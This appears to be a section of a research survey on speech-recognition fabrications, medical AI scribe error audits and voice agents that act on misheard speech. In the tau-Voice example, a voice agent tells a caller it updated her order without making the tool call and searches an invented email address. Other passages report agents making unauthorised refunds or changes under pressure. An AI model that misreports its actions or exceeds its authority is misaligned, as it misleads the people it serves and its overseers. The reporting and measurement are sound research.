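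### Training on silence and on spoken phrases

The Malaysian developer Mesolitica retrained a version of Whisper, partly on non-speech audio. Of the five models in Zolkepli's benchmark, this one wrote words least often when nobody was speaking, doing so for 16.7% of the room-tone clips and 9.3% of the non-speech sounds. But it also returned nothing for 58.0% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated several times, and it recovered 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

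Training on silence may not have caused all of this. Mesolitica had tuned the model for Malay, and it had become much worse at most other languages. The spoken phrases came from 83 languages.

Zolkepli then ran a more controlled experiment on large-v3, with 33 pairs of training runs. One run in each pair used mostly non-speech audio with empty transcripts, plus some Malay speech and repeated phrases. The other used the same material plus 22,845 correctly transcribed clips of synthetic voices speaking phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". These clips were meant to make the model use the audio to tell a real "thank you" from an invented one.

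Adding the spoken phrases reduced the share of voice-free clips with invented words in 31 of the 33 pairs, by a median of about 12 percentage points. It improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32 pairs, by a median of about 19 points. The table shows the original model and two of the pairs.

| Version of large-v3 | Voice-free clips with words | Spoken phrases recovered | English word error rate | Character error rate, 58 languages |
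|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Pair A, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Pair A, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Pair B, without spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| Pair B, with spoken phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |

Zolkepli considers the version of pair A with spoken phrases the best overall. It wrote words for only one of the 42 room-tone clips, down from 26. However, pairs A and B are the two exceptions where the spoken phrases led to more invented words, although they rescued a good deal of real speech. Every retrained version was worse than the original across the 58 languages.

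The original's 99.9% is high partly because Zolkepli had gathered these clips from recordings on which large-v3 had already failed, so almost any change to the model would have lowered it. The comparison within each pair is more reliable, but it doesn't show that the choice of phrases mattered. Adding them also cut the share of clips with empty transcripts from 77% to 47%, and the same amount of unrelated speech might have helped just as much. Synthetic voices spoke both the training and test phrases, so the gains may be smaller with real speakers.

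How readily a recogniser should leave out doubtful speech depends on its use. For an agent that cancels orders by phone, an invented "yes" may do more harm than a missed one, because the agent can repeat the question if it gets no answer. If a recogniser drops a faint "I'm allergic to penicillin" during a medical consultation, the doctor may never notice the omission. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping uncertain passages and flagging them for another transcription or for human review, which would avoid some of these losses but require more work.

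### Models trained on Whisper's transcripts

Human transcripts are expensive, so developers often run Whisper on unlabelled recordings and train a new recogniser on the result. Gaido and colleagues used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe 441,000 hours of speech in 23 European languages and released the transcripts for this purpose. Other developers have used Whisper's transcripts to train Distil-Whisper, a smaller and faster version, and to build Granary, a collection used to train some of Nvidia's recognisers.

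The new model could learn fabrications from the transcripts, so developers try to filter them out. Filtering seems to improve accuracy on speech. Gaido and colleagues trained a recogniser for Maltese, on which Whisper had a word error rate of 80.8%. Their recogniser's rate was 39.4% with unfiltered transcripts and 23.8% after they removed fabrications and recordings in other languages.

Zolkepli argues that filtering can also preserve the fault. When a developer deletes a music clip wrongly transcribed as "thank you for watching", the new model's training data loses an example where the correct transcript is empty. With almost no such examples, the model may fall back on common phrases, as Whisper does.

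The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test any of these newer models on silence. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of Distil-Whisper found it less prone to fabrication than Whisper on long recordings, which is some evidence against the argument. Nvidia also added non-speech audio to the training data of one of its models. Fabrications by other recognisers don't settle the question either, because a model could learn to fabricate from flawed web transcripts in its own training data. A better test would be to train two models on the same recordings, one with Whisper's transcripts and one with human transcripts, and compare them on audio without speech.

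### Commercial recognisers in 2026

Vendors still promote their newest recognisers mainly on how well they transcribe speech. In September 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* announced first place on FLEURS, a multilingual speech benchmark. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 1.5 Model Card* cites that earlier version's word error rate on English speech as evidence that it copes with noise.

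An independent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, averages word error rates over three collections of speech. One consists of long earnings calls, where text invented during a pause would count as an error but hardly change the score. None of these figures measures how often a product writes text from audio that contains no speech.

Newer kinds of model can also fail in this way. *HalluAudio* (2026) reports how 11 audio models answered the question "What does the speaker say in the recording?" about a clip with no intelligible speech. One correctly identified white noise. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a line about rising tuition costs, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote "She asked if I had seen the movie", and two others gave the familiar "Thank you for watching!" and "and subscribe for more videos!" The question wrongly implied that there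 was a speaker, and the example doesn't show how often such answers occur. Both named models are also well behind current ones.

Recognisers built on large language models can also fail in other ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists repetition with no basis in the audio, unwanted translation, severe deletion and "instruction execution". In instruction execution, the recogniser acts on a spoken request instead of transcribing it, so the next program may receive an answer in place of the speaker's words.

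## Three commercial medical scribes tested on the same consultations

In August 2026, Sebastian Fox and three colleagues published *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial medical scribes. They ran the same 142 staged consultations through each scribe and found at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes. They identify the products only as Scribes A, B and C.

Fox and colleagues did the study at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems and could benefit if hospitals tested their scribes more. The audit used none of Composo's products. The researchers released their methods and the evidence from the transcripts, but withheld the notes because of the vendors' terms of service. Outsiders therefore cannot check these notes, though they can repeat the audit on others.

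### How the researchers counted failures

Of the 142 consultations, 57 were recordings of British clinicians talking to actors and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40, and in 30 of them planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation, using different templates, and the other two scribes wrote one. One consultation was missing for Scribes A and B, so there were 565 notes in total.

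Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, searched every note for errors 12 times. Eleven searches each covered one known type of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth covered anything else. The searches found 13,678 candidate errors, and the model rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each of these candidates with the note and the transcript. They had instructions to reject a candidate if they could reasonably defend the note. Both models upheld 423 candidates. They disagreed on 812, and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld 195 of those, bringing the total upheld to 618.

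Claude Opus 5 was reviewing some of its own work, but it rejected 90.6% of the candidates, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.5. A bigger weakness is that nobody checked the 7,780 candidates it discarded before the review. The researchers also don't know how many errors all 12 searches missed.

Several searches often found the same mistake, and the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Their main figure avoids this double counting by counting notes instead. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one upheld failure, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.0% to 35.6%.

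None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities lowers the rate to 27.3%. Excluding invented calendar dates as well lowers it to 24.8%, because 37 of the 177 notes had no errors other than these two kinds. A scribe with access to a record might still get some of these details wrong, and might avoid other errors, so 24.8% is only a rough guide to how it would perform.

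The overall rate also depended on the mix of consultations. The rate was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American visits and 18.3% for the scripts with planted traps, so the traps did not inflate the overall rate.

### What the scribes got wrong

Scribes B and C recorded physical examinations in ten consultations where the transcript shows that none took place. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet Scribe C's note described the patient's rash under "physical examination". Someone reading the note later would assume that a clinician had seen the rash.

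Other products make similar mistakes. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, tested six scribes on four staged consultations. Some scribes put information in the examination findings section although there had been no physical examination.

A consultation about chest pain produced a more dangerous error. The patient's answer to a question about allergies is inaudible on the recording, but Scribe B's note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, when a safe note would have said the answer was unclear. Doctors give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack because it helps stop blood clots from growing, so a doctor who trusted this note might withhold aspirin from a patient who needed it. It is unclear whether Scribe B's recogniser transcribed a muffled sound as "aspirin" or its language model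 added the allergy.

The scribes filled other gaps in the same way. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug that nobody had mentioned. Invented names and sexes accounted for 93 of the 618 findings. The researchers did not count how often a scribe left such a gap blank, so these cases do not show how often the scribes guess.

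Some notes recorded plans as completed actions. In one consultation, reception still had to arrange an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), but Scribe C recorded that the clinic had performed it that day. A doctor reading the note later could conclude that someone had already checked the patient's heart. In another case, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and Scribe C listed both as prescribed.

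Scribes A and B both made errors when a clinician changed their mind. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, but immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a brace instead. Scribe A's note read "Thumb spica applied". The clinician did mention the splint, so this is not strictly a fabrication, and a program that checked the note by searching the transcript for "thumb spica" would pass it. All 11 findings of this kind came from this one consultation, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

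### Errors in hearing and errors in writing

Scribes B and C received audio recordings, but Scribe A received written transcripts, so none of its errors can have come from mishearing. Even so, 21.3% of Scribe A's notes contained an upheld failure, such as the splint error.

Scribe A also tended to leave out the diagnosis. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but did not name the illness. The audit found a group of these omissions from 22 consultations, all in notes by Scribe A, so the format of its notes may be the cause.

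The other two scribes had higher failure rates, at 40.4% and 42.3%. Mishearing could explain part of the difference. Scribe C, for example, recorded Cetraben, a skin treatment, as cetirizine, an antihistamine. But the products probably also differ in how they write notes, and mishearing can't explain why a note recorded a physical examination during a telephone call. To separate transcription errors from note-writing errors, researchers would have to run one product on the audio and again on a correct transcript, much as Su and colleagues varied the transcripts behind their nursing notes.

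Access to the patient's chart does not prevent mishearing either. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe a scribe at their Amsterdam hospital that can match a spoken "diuretic" to the drug and dose in the chart. It still wrote the Dutch for "plant care" instead of pantoprazole, a stomach drug, and turned nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient reported no fun.

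One of the product's drafts included the advice "continue chemotherapy" after a patient described their history of cancer. The product probably introduced the error when writing the draft, since the patient had talked about cancer but the cardiologists considered the advice outside their scope. These anecdotes come from two doctors who find the product useful and don't give an error rate.

### What two clinicians made of the findings

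AI models did all the searching and reviewing in the audit, so Fox and colleagues had two clinicians check samples of the results. One was a physician co-author who had designed the method, and the other had no part in the study. Each saw the full notes and transcripts, along with a mix of upheld findings and candidates that the AI reviewers had rejected, without knowing which were which.

| | Upheld findings judged genuine | Rejected candidates judged genuine |
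|---|---|---|
| Physician author | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

The first column suggests that few of the 618 findings are false alarms, but the samples are small, and either result is consistent with as few as about 76% or 77% of the findings being genuine.

The second column makes the first harder to interpret. The clinicians accepted all 13 candidates that the AI reviewers had rejected, so they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. Perhaps nearly all the items were real errors, since the AI reviewers had strict instructions and had rated these 13 as important despite rejecting them. But clinicians may also tend to agree when someone shows them a supposed error. Showing them some false error reports would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not include any.

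The two clinicians judged different items, so their answers do not show whether they would agree. Clinicians often disagree on such questions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement scored 0.24, where 0 is expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How one instruction changed the count

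To find out how much their method affected the result, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors. They changed only the instruction, not the evidence or settings.

The original instruction told the model to "be a hard skeptic" and to reject a candidate if uncertain. The new one told it to judge candidates as an informal reviewer would before signing a note, and to uphold any error worth correcting "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice". The share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

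| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The audit's result also depended on which model reviewed the notes. GPT-5.5 alone would have found failures in more than half of them. The models' combined result was close to Claude Opus 5's own, partly because GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict as Claude Opus 5 in 531 of the 812 disagreements across the full audit.

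None of the rows gives the true error rate, because the reviewers were partly answering different questions. On these notes, the strict reviewers together upheld 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%. A symptom under the wrong heading is a flaw in the note, but it may not mislead anyone about what the patient said.

Strict reviewing also makes easily checked errors more likely to be upheld. In the full audit, the reviewers upheld 32.2% of candidate errors involving wrong doses or measurements and 24.6% of those involving fabricated content, but only 4.5% of those in which a note presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. Reviewers can check a dose directly against the transcript, but they can often find some defence for a loosely worded plan. Errors like the ECG that had not yet happened may therefore be much more common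 than the audit's count suggests.

Vendors' own research also shows that the share of notes flagged depends on what counts as supported. According to Fox and colleagues, Vachhani and colleagues (2026) reduced that share from 35.2% to 9.1% for one product by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported.

NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but Fox and colleagues found no official standard for producing one, so a supplier could choose a lenient method. They cite a vendor's 90.2% score for capturing information, in which missing facts counted as defects only if they were major or critical.

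### Reading other published error rates

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The researchers work at Tortus, which makes a medical scribe. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of staged consultations. Doctors checked all 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 191 of them, or 1.47%.

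Much of the gap between 1.47% and 31.3% comes from the unit. The notes averaged about 29 sentences each. If hallucinations were spread randomly over the sentences, the share of notes with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 35%

The actual share was probably lower, because the hallucinations were spread unevenly. The researchers tried 18 versions of the process, with 25 notes each, and one version produced 54 hallucinations. They judged that version too poor to be useful.

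One of the best versions produced three hallucinations and no major omissions in its 25 notes. Better instructions to the language model can reduce errors. But the researchers picked this version after seeing the results, so it might do worse on new consultations.

Staged consultations let researchers test several products on identical material, but real consultations are longer and messier and cover more specialties. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues studied real visits at a Californian health system in the summer of 2024. Physicians who had volunteered to try a scribe rated 356 draft notes from their own appointments.

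| What the physicians reported | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% |
| Any quality concern | 32.0% |
| An error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

The reported errors included a statement that a patient was taking methadone and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

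The 32.0% is close to the audit's 31.3%, but this may be a coincidence. The physicians judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and took a median of 38 seconds to enter their ratings. They may have missed errors that a comparison with a transcript would reveal. In another study by Bergman and colleagues, again cited by Fox and colleagues, unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a vendor's notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%.

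Published studies also differ on which errors are most common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings in the three-scribe audit, but they made up more than half of the errors in earlier audits. The strict instruction explains part of the difference, because the AI reviewers upheld only 6.1% of proposed omissions.

The reviewers also treated a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. That explained ten of the 40 rejected omissions the researchers examined. A doctor who looks for a drug allergy under "Allergies" might consider it missing even if the note mentions it elsewhere.

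AI reviewers may also be worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones. In the team's companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, models could usually tell notes with added or altered content from accurate ones, scoring 0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. When a fact was missing, they scored 0.50 to 0.63. The audit included a dedicated search for omissions, which may have helped, but no one measured how many omissions it missed.

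The difference nearly disappears when omissions are counted per note. The audit found an upheld omission in 15.4% of notes, compared with the 18% that Taylor and colleagues reported.

The balance between omissions and hallucinations also depends on whether minor errors are counted. Asgari and colleagues found 1,712 omitted sentences and 191 hallucinated ones, so omissions made up 90% of all errors. Among errors that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, omissions made up 77% (286 omissions and 84 hallucinations). Their share was lower because 44% of hallucinations were that serious, compared with 17% of omissions.

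Omissions are not the majority of errors in every task. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, and only ten of these errors were omissions. In one of the other 36, it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

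### Comparison with notes written by people

The three-scribe audit did not include notes written by clinicians, so it can't show whether scribes make more mistakes than people do. It also did not test whether a clinician would catch the errors before signing. Studies that compare scribes with people have given mixed results.

NEJM Clinician describes a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration, in which 11 scribes and human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits. Raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. According to Fox and colleagues, the human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality. Some recordings were difficult, with accented speech, background noise or speakers in masks. Writing from a recording is also easier for clinicians than documenting a visit while treating the patient.

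*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small outpatient trial, compared 18 pairs of scribe and clinician notes, each pair from the same appointment. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for the clinicians' notes, mainly because they were more thorough and better organised. They scored slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 out of 5, compared with 4.83), but a difference this small could be due to chance.

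Results can also depend on the patient's age. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a study that compared an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI's notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults, but worse for children.

Overall quality scores are weak evidence about fabrication, because good organisation can offset an invented fact in the score. They can also be unreliable. The Veterans Health Administration study and the outpatient trial both used versions of the PDQI-9 rating scale. Fox and colleagues report that when Walker and colleagues (2017) had 220 emergency notes rated twice on the original scale, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.07.

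Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note on consultations from the same collection. The AI notes in their own study averaged about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones. The AI did slightly better on these figures, but the two studies used different reviewers and definitions, which could easily account for the difference.

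In a vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, Palm and colleagues (2025) applied the same standard to the scribe's and physicians' notes for the same visits. They reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Some of the statements counted as hallucinations in the physicians' notes may be true, because a physician can record something seen during the visit that nobody said aloud.

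*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a large randomised trial, divided 238 physicians into three groups to test two scribes, but it collected reports of errors by survey and did not audit the notes. A more informative trial would check both the scribes' and the physicians' notes against recordings of the visits, using the same published review standard.

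## Agents that act on misheard speech and misread images

Some customer-service agents now change records while the caller is still on the phone. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) cites Yuma Voice AI, a vendor whose agent identifies a caller, looks up an order, asks for spoken confirmation and then changes an address, cancels the order or issues a refund. A refund may go through before anyone has read the transcript, whereas a doctor can correct a medical scribe's draft before signing it.

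### From a misheard number to a completed order

Suppose a clinic manager phones a supplier and says, "Send fifteen boxes of gloves." The recogniser writes "fifty".

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Transcript | "Send fifty boxes of gloves." |
| Choice of tool | The agent correctly chooses the ordering tool. |
| Arguments | Item: gloves. Quantity: 50. |
| Execution | The ordering system accepts the call, because 50 is a valid quantity. |
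| Report | "Your gloves are on the way." |

Only the recogniser made a mistake. The agent's report was true, but it didn't mention the fifty boxes, the one detail that would have alerted the manager. Even then, the manager could have objected only after the order had gone through.

The report can also be false, so *Voice Agents* distinguishes between producing a tool call, sending it and establishing what happened afterwards. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of simulated phone calls, in which a program plays the customer and a commercial voice agent answers.

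The customer, "Mei Patel", wanted to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct her address. Before she had given any contact details, the agent searched for the account of pat.doe@example.com, an email address that nobody had mentioned. The search failed, and the agent later identified her by her name and zip code. It corrected the address in her profile and offered to correct it on a pending order. She agreed, and the agent told her that it had updated the order, but it never made the tool call. She thanked it and ended the conversation. The agent had made one of the four changes she needed.

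The invented email address did no harm because it matched no account. But the benchmark's rules let an agent identify a caller by email address alone. If the address had belonged to another customer, the agent could have opened that person's account.

Developers can train agents not to report success falsely. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice model that may tell the user it is starting work but must not claim success before the task is complete. This rule would have helped Mei Patel, but not the clinic manager, whose order had gone through.

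### Which words change the action

Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured how often speech recognition errors change a tool call. Their test, SpeechEvalX, has 594 short English requests in synthetic speech, of which 540 require a particular tool call and 54 require none. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, received either the correct transcript or one produced by a speech recogniser, and a program checked whether the model took the right action.

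| Transcript | Word error rate | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | – | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% |

With Whisper's transcripts, the number of wrong actions rose from 105 to 149. The language model's own mistakes therefore outnumbered the 44 that the recogniser added, and a stronger model would probably have made fewer.

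To find out which errors matter most, the researchers took 210 of the requests and made seven versions of each transcript, each with a single edit to a different kind of word. Some edits happened to turn a wrong action into a right one, so the net loss subtracts these. Edits to numbers, for example, made 51 right actions wrong and 5 wrong actions right, for a net loss of (51 − 5) / 210 = 21.9%.

| Altered word | Actions that became wrong | Actions that became right | Net loss (percentage points) |
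|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "don't" | 58 | 4 | 25.7 |
| Number, date or identifier | 51 | 5 | 21.9 |
| Name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 |
| Word that signals the request, such as "cancel" | 30 | 4 | 12.4 |
| Other detail that the tool needs | 24 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Other unimportant word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |

Word error rate weights all these edits equally, but altering a number did about eight times as much harm as altering a function word. A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed nearly the same pattern.

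The losses for numbers are surprisingly low. If "22" becomes "32", the agent can't recover the original from the sentence alone, so nearly every such edit should lead to a wrong action. Perhaps many of the edits left a clue, such as "to" in place of "two". The table probably understates the risk for an agent that receives a wrong but plausible number.

The recognisers' own errors followed a similar pattern. The agent acted wrongly on 20 of the 42 transcripts with a negation error and 35 of the 104 with a number error, but on only 19 of the 201 with a function-word error. Some transcripts contained several errors, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each kind.

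In the editing experiment, 103 of the 216 actions that became wrong (47.7%) used the right tool and fields but contained a wrong value. These errors are especially hard to stop because software can reject a tool call with a missing field, but a wrong quantity or date usually looks valid.

Larger commercial models make the same kind of mistake. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted written tool-calling tests into synthetic speech and examined cases where a model made the right call from text but failed on the audio. Wrong values accounted for 57.2% of these failures for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and 54.3% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5. Another 25.8% and 37.4%, respectively, were wrong decisions about whether to use a tool. Chance probably explains some of the failures, because these models can answer the same question differently each time.

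### Misheard names and identity checks

An agent that mishears a name or an order number often can't find the customer's record. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the same customer-service tasks in speech and in text. One copy of the model Qwen3-Omni played the customer and another played the agent, which took in audio directly, with no separate speech recogniser.

| Problem | Speech | Text |
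|---|---|---|
| Agent used a misheard or wrong value | 32% | 2% |
| Tool errors | 42% | 26% |
| Agent kept repeating a failed call | 29% | 18% |

In a typical failure, the agent misheard one character of an order number, the database returned an error, and the agent repeated the same call until it reached the limit of 50 steps. The database prevented a wrong action because a misheard order number rarely matches a real one, but it would not have stopped a misheard quantity.

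Some agents also made changes they had no authority to make, especially when the caller was insistent. The researchers suspect that an emotional voice puts more pressure on the agent than written words. But they didn't count unauthorized changes in the text conversations, so they can't show that speech made these changes more common.

Identity checks were also the main obstacle in *τ-Voice*. GPT-5 completed 85% of the benchmark's 278 tasks in text. Three commercial voice agents, released between December 2025 and February 2026, completed 31% to 51% with clear American speech, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-4.1, an older text model that does not reason at length before answering, completed 54%, so mishearing is not the only reason for the gap between GPT-5 and the voice agents.

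Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls from tasks that became too hard for the agent in speech or noisy speech. They blamed the agent for 77 of the failures, including 29 reasoning errors, 26 transcription errors and 12 hallucinations. Agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and then could not help the caller further.

Agents may act on misheard speech more often with some callers than with others. On retail tasks, varied accents reduced the success rate of xAI's agent from 48% to 30%, while the rate for Google's agent fell only from 45% to 44%. The accents were synthetic, so results might differ for real speakers.

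Training can reduce these failures. Fan and colleagues had their agent attempt each task four times and adjusted the model towards the better attempts. At first, all four attempts usually failed, which left nothing to learn from. They therefore added 0.1 points for each successful tool call and subtracted 0.1 for each failed one, which raised the share of useful comparisons from 16% to 99.6%.

The trained agent completed 53% of the tasks in Ray and colleagues' benchmark, up from 24%, and recovered from 62% of mishearings, up from 42%. It had learned to ask callers to spell their names and to search by another detail when a lookup failed. Unauthorised changes fell from 23% of tasks to 10%, which is still high for an agent that can issue refunds.

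The scoring has a weakness, because a tool call with a wrong but valid value also earns the 0.1 points. A final comparison with the correct database exposes the mistake in training, but no such comparison happens in a real phone call.

### Can a language model repair the transcript?

Recognition errors may matter less as language models improve, because a strong model can often work out what the speaker meant. This works well when an agent has only a few possible tasks. *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that lets surgeons call up patient data, CT scans and 3D models by voice during robotic surgery. Whisper transcribes each command, and the language model Gemma 3 corrects the transcript and chooses the tool.

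The researchers tested 240 commands. The agent handled 65.8% of them without an error at any stage, including transcription. The success rate rose to 89.2% when they also counted commands where a later stage repaired an earlier error. It reached 95.8% when the speaker could restate commands the agent had rejected.

Whisper often transcribed "CT" as "city". Gemma could easily correct this because the researchers had told it to make the replacement and none of the agent's functions involved cities. The researchers wrote both the commands and the correction rules, so the agent might do worse with surgeons who phrase things differently.

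The researchers also gave the agent 15 requests that it could not fulfil, and it accepted three as valid, including "Is the patient's vital sign stable?" It had no data on vital signs, so it either displayed the previous information or hid the display. A surgeon who asks about vital signs and sees old information could mistake it for the answer.

Transcription errors are harder to repair when the speaker could be asking about anything. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, tested four language models on 1,500 spoken questions about written passages. In light noise, the models kept about 99% of the score they achieved with error-free questions. In the heaviest noise, where the speech recognizer Whisper got about half the characters wrong, they kept only 63% to 71%, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones by this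 measure.

The researchers also warned the models that the question might contain recognition errors. The warning changed the two larger models' scores by less than one percentage point and slightly lowered the scores of the two smaller models.

All four models are now old, and a current one might infer more. In one example, the recogniser wrote "first dynasty" for "Qing dynasty", and a good model could guess the right dynasty from the rest of the passage. But no model can infer from "fifty boxes" alone that the caller said "fifteen".

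A language model can also damage a correct transcript. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition*, gave a language model a speech recogniser's five best guesses and asked it for a corrected transcript. On financial news, 64% of its edits replaced a correct word with a wrong one. Giving the model rules based on its past mistakes, such as "keep the verbatim ASR token; do not normalize," reduced the share of harmful edits to 35%.

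| Recordings | Word error rate without repair | With simple repair | With learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-travel requests | 7.9% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Clear audiobook speech | 1.8% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Repair helped when the recogniser had made many errors but slightly hurt when it had made few. Many of the harmful edits probably changed only the format, such as writing "$5" for "five dollars", which would not affect what an agent does. A more serious risk is that the model replaces an unusual but correct value, such as a rare drug dose, with a more common one.

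### Models that take audio directly

Some newer models choose an action directly from audio, without a transcript. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared small models of this kind with pipelines that used Whisper and a language model of similar size. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, the larger direct model got 55.3% of smart-home commands exactly right, against 44.8% for the pipeline. In quiet conditions, the two were almost level at 90.2% and 89.7%.

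In one noisy recording, the user said, "Turn off the screen brightness." Whisper transcribed this as "turn off this room privately", and the language model switched off a privacy mode. The direct model correctly set the brightness to zero. In another recording, Whisper correctly transcribed a request for rap music, but the direct model produced a request for rock. The direct models generally had a clearer advantage in identifying the type of request than in getting exact names and values right, and wrong values are the hardest errors for later software to catch.

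A direct model also did better in Jung and Choi's test, scoring 63.0% in the heaviest noise, compared with 51.8% for a pipeline with a similar language model. Part of this gap must come from the direct model being better at answering the questions, because it scored 85.0% on clear audio, while the pipeline's language model scored only 81.9% with perfectly transcribed questions.

Among the larger models that Laskar and colleagues tested, neither design was consistently better. The table shows their scores on 313 requests that required a tool call.

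| Model | Original text | Direct audio | Recogniser's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Audio can also contain information that a transcript leaves out. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) kept the words of 183 scenarios the same but changed the sound, and with it the right action. In one, the voice placing a bet is a child's. When the sound required a protective response, 28 systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time on average, compared with 58% for a pipeline that received only the words. Direct audio helped, but when the leading systems failed, they had usually detected the cue, so better detection alone would not have fixed most of their mistakes.

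Without a transcript, mistakes are also harder to trace. If a log contains only the request for rock music, an investigator can't tell whether the model misheard "rap" or made the mistake later.

### When nobody made a request

These experiments mostly test mistranscription, where the caller asked for something and the agent typically got one detail wrong. When a recogniser instead fabricates a request from silence, the agent should usually do nothing.

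Many agents are worse at refraining from tool calls than at making them. Laskar and colleagues also tested requests where the model should not have called a tool, for example because it needed to ask a question first.

| Model | Correct when a tool was needed | Correct when no tool was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 92.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 85.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 74.1% | 58.8% |

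Somebody had spoken in all these cases, so the figures don't measure how agents respond to fabricated speech. But an agent that calls tools too readily is unlikely to question an invented request that sounds reasonable.

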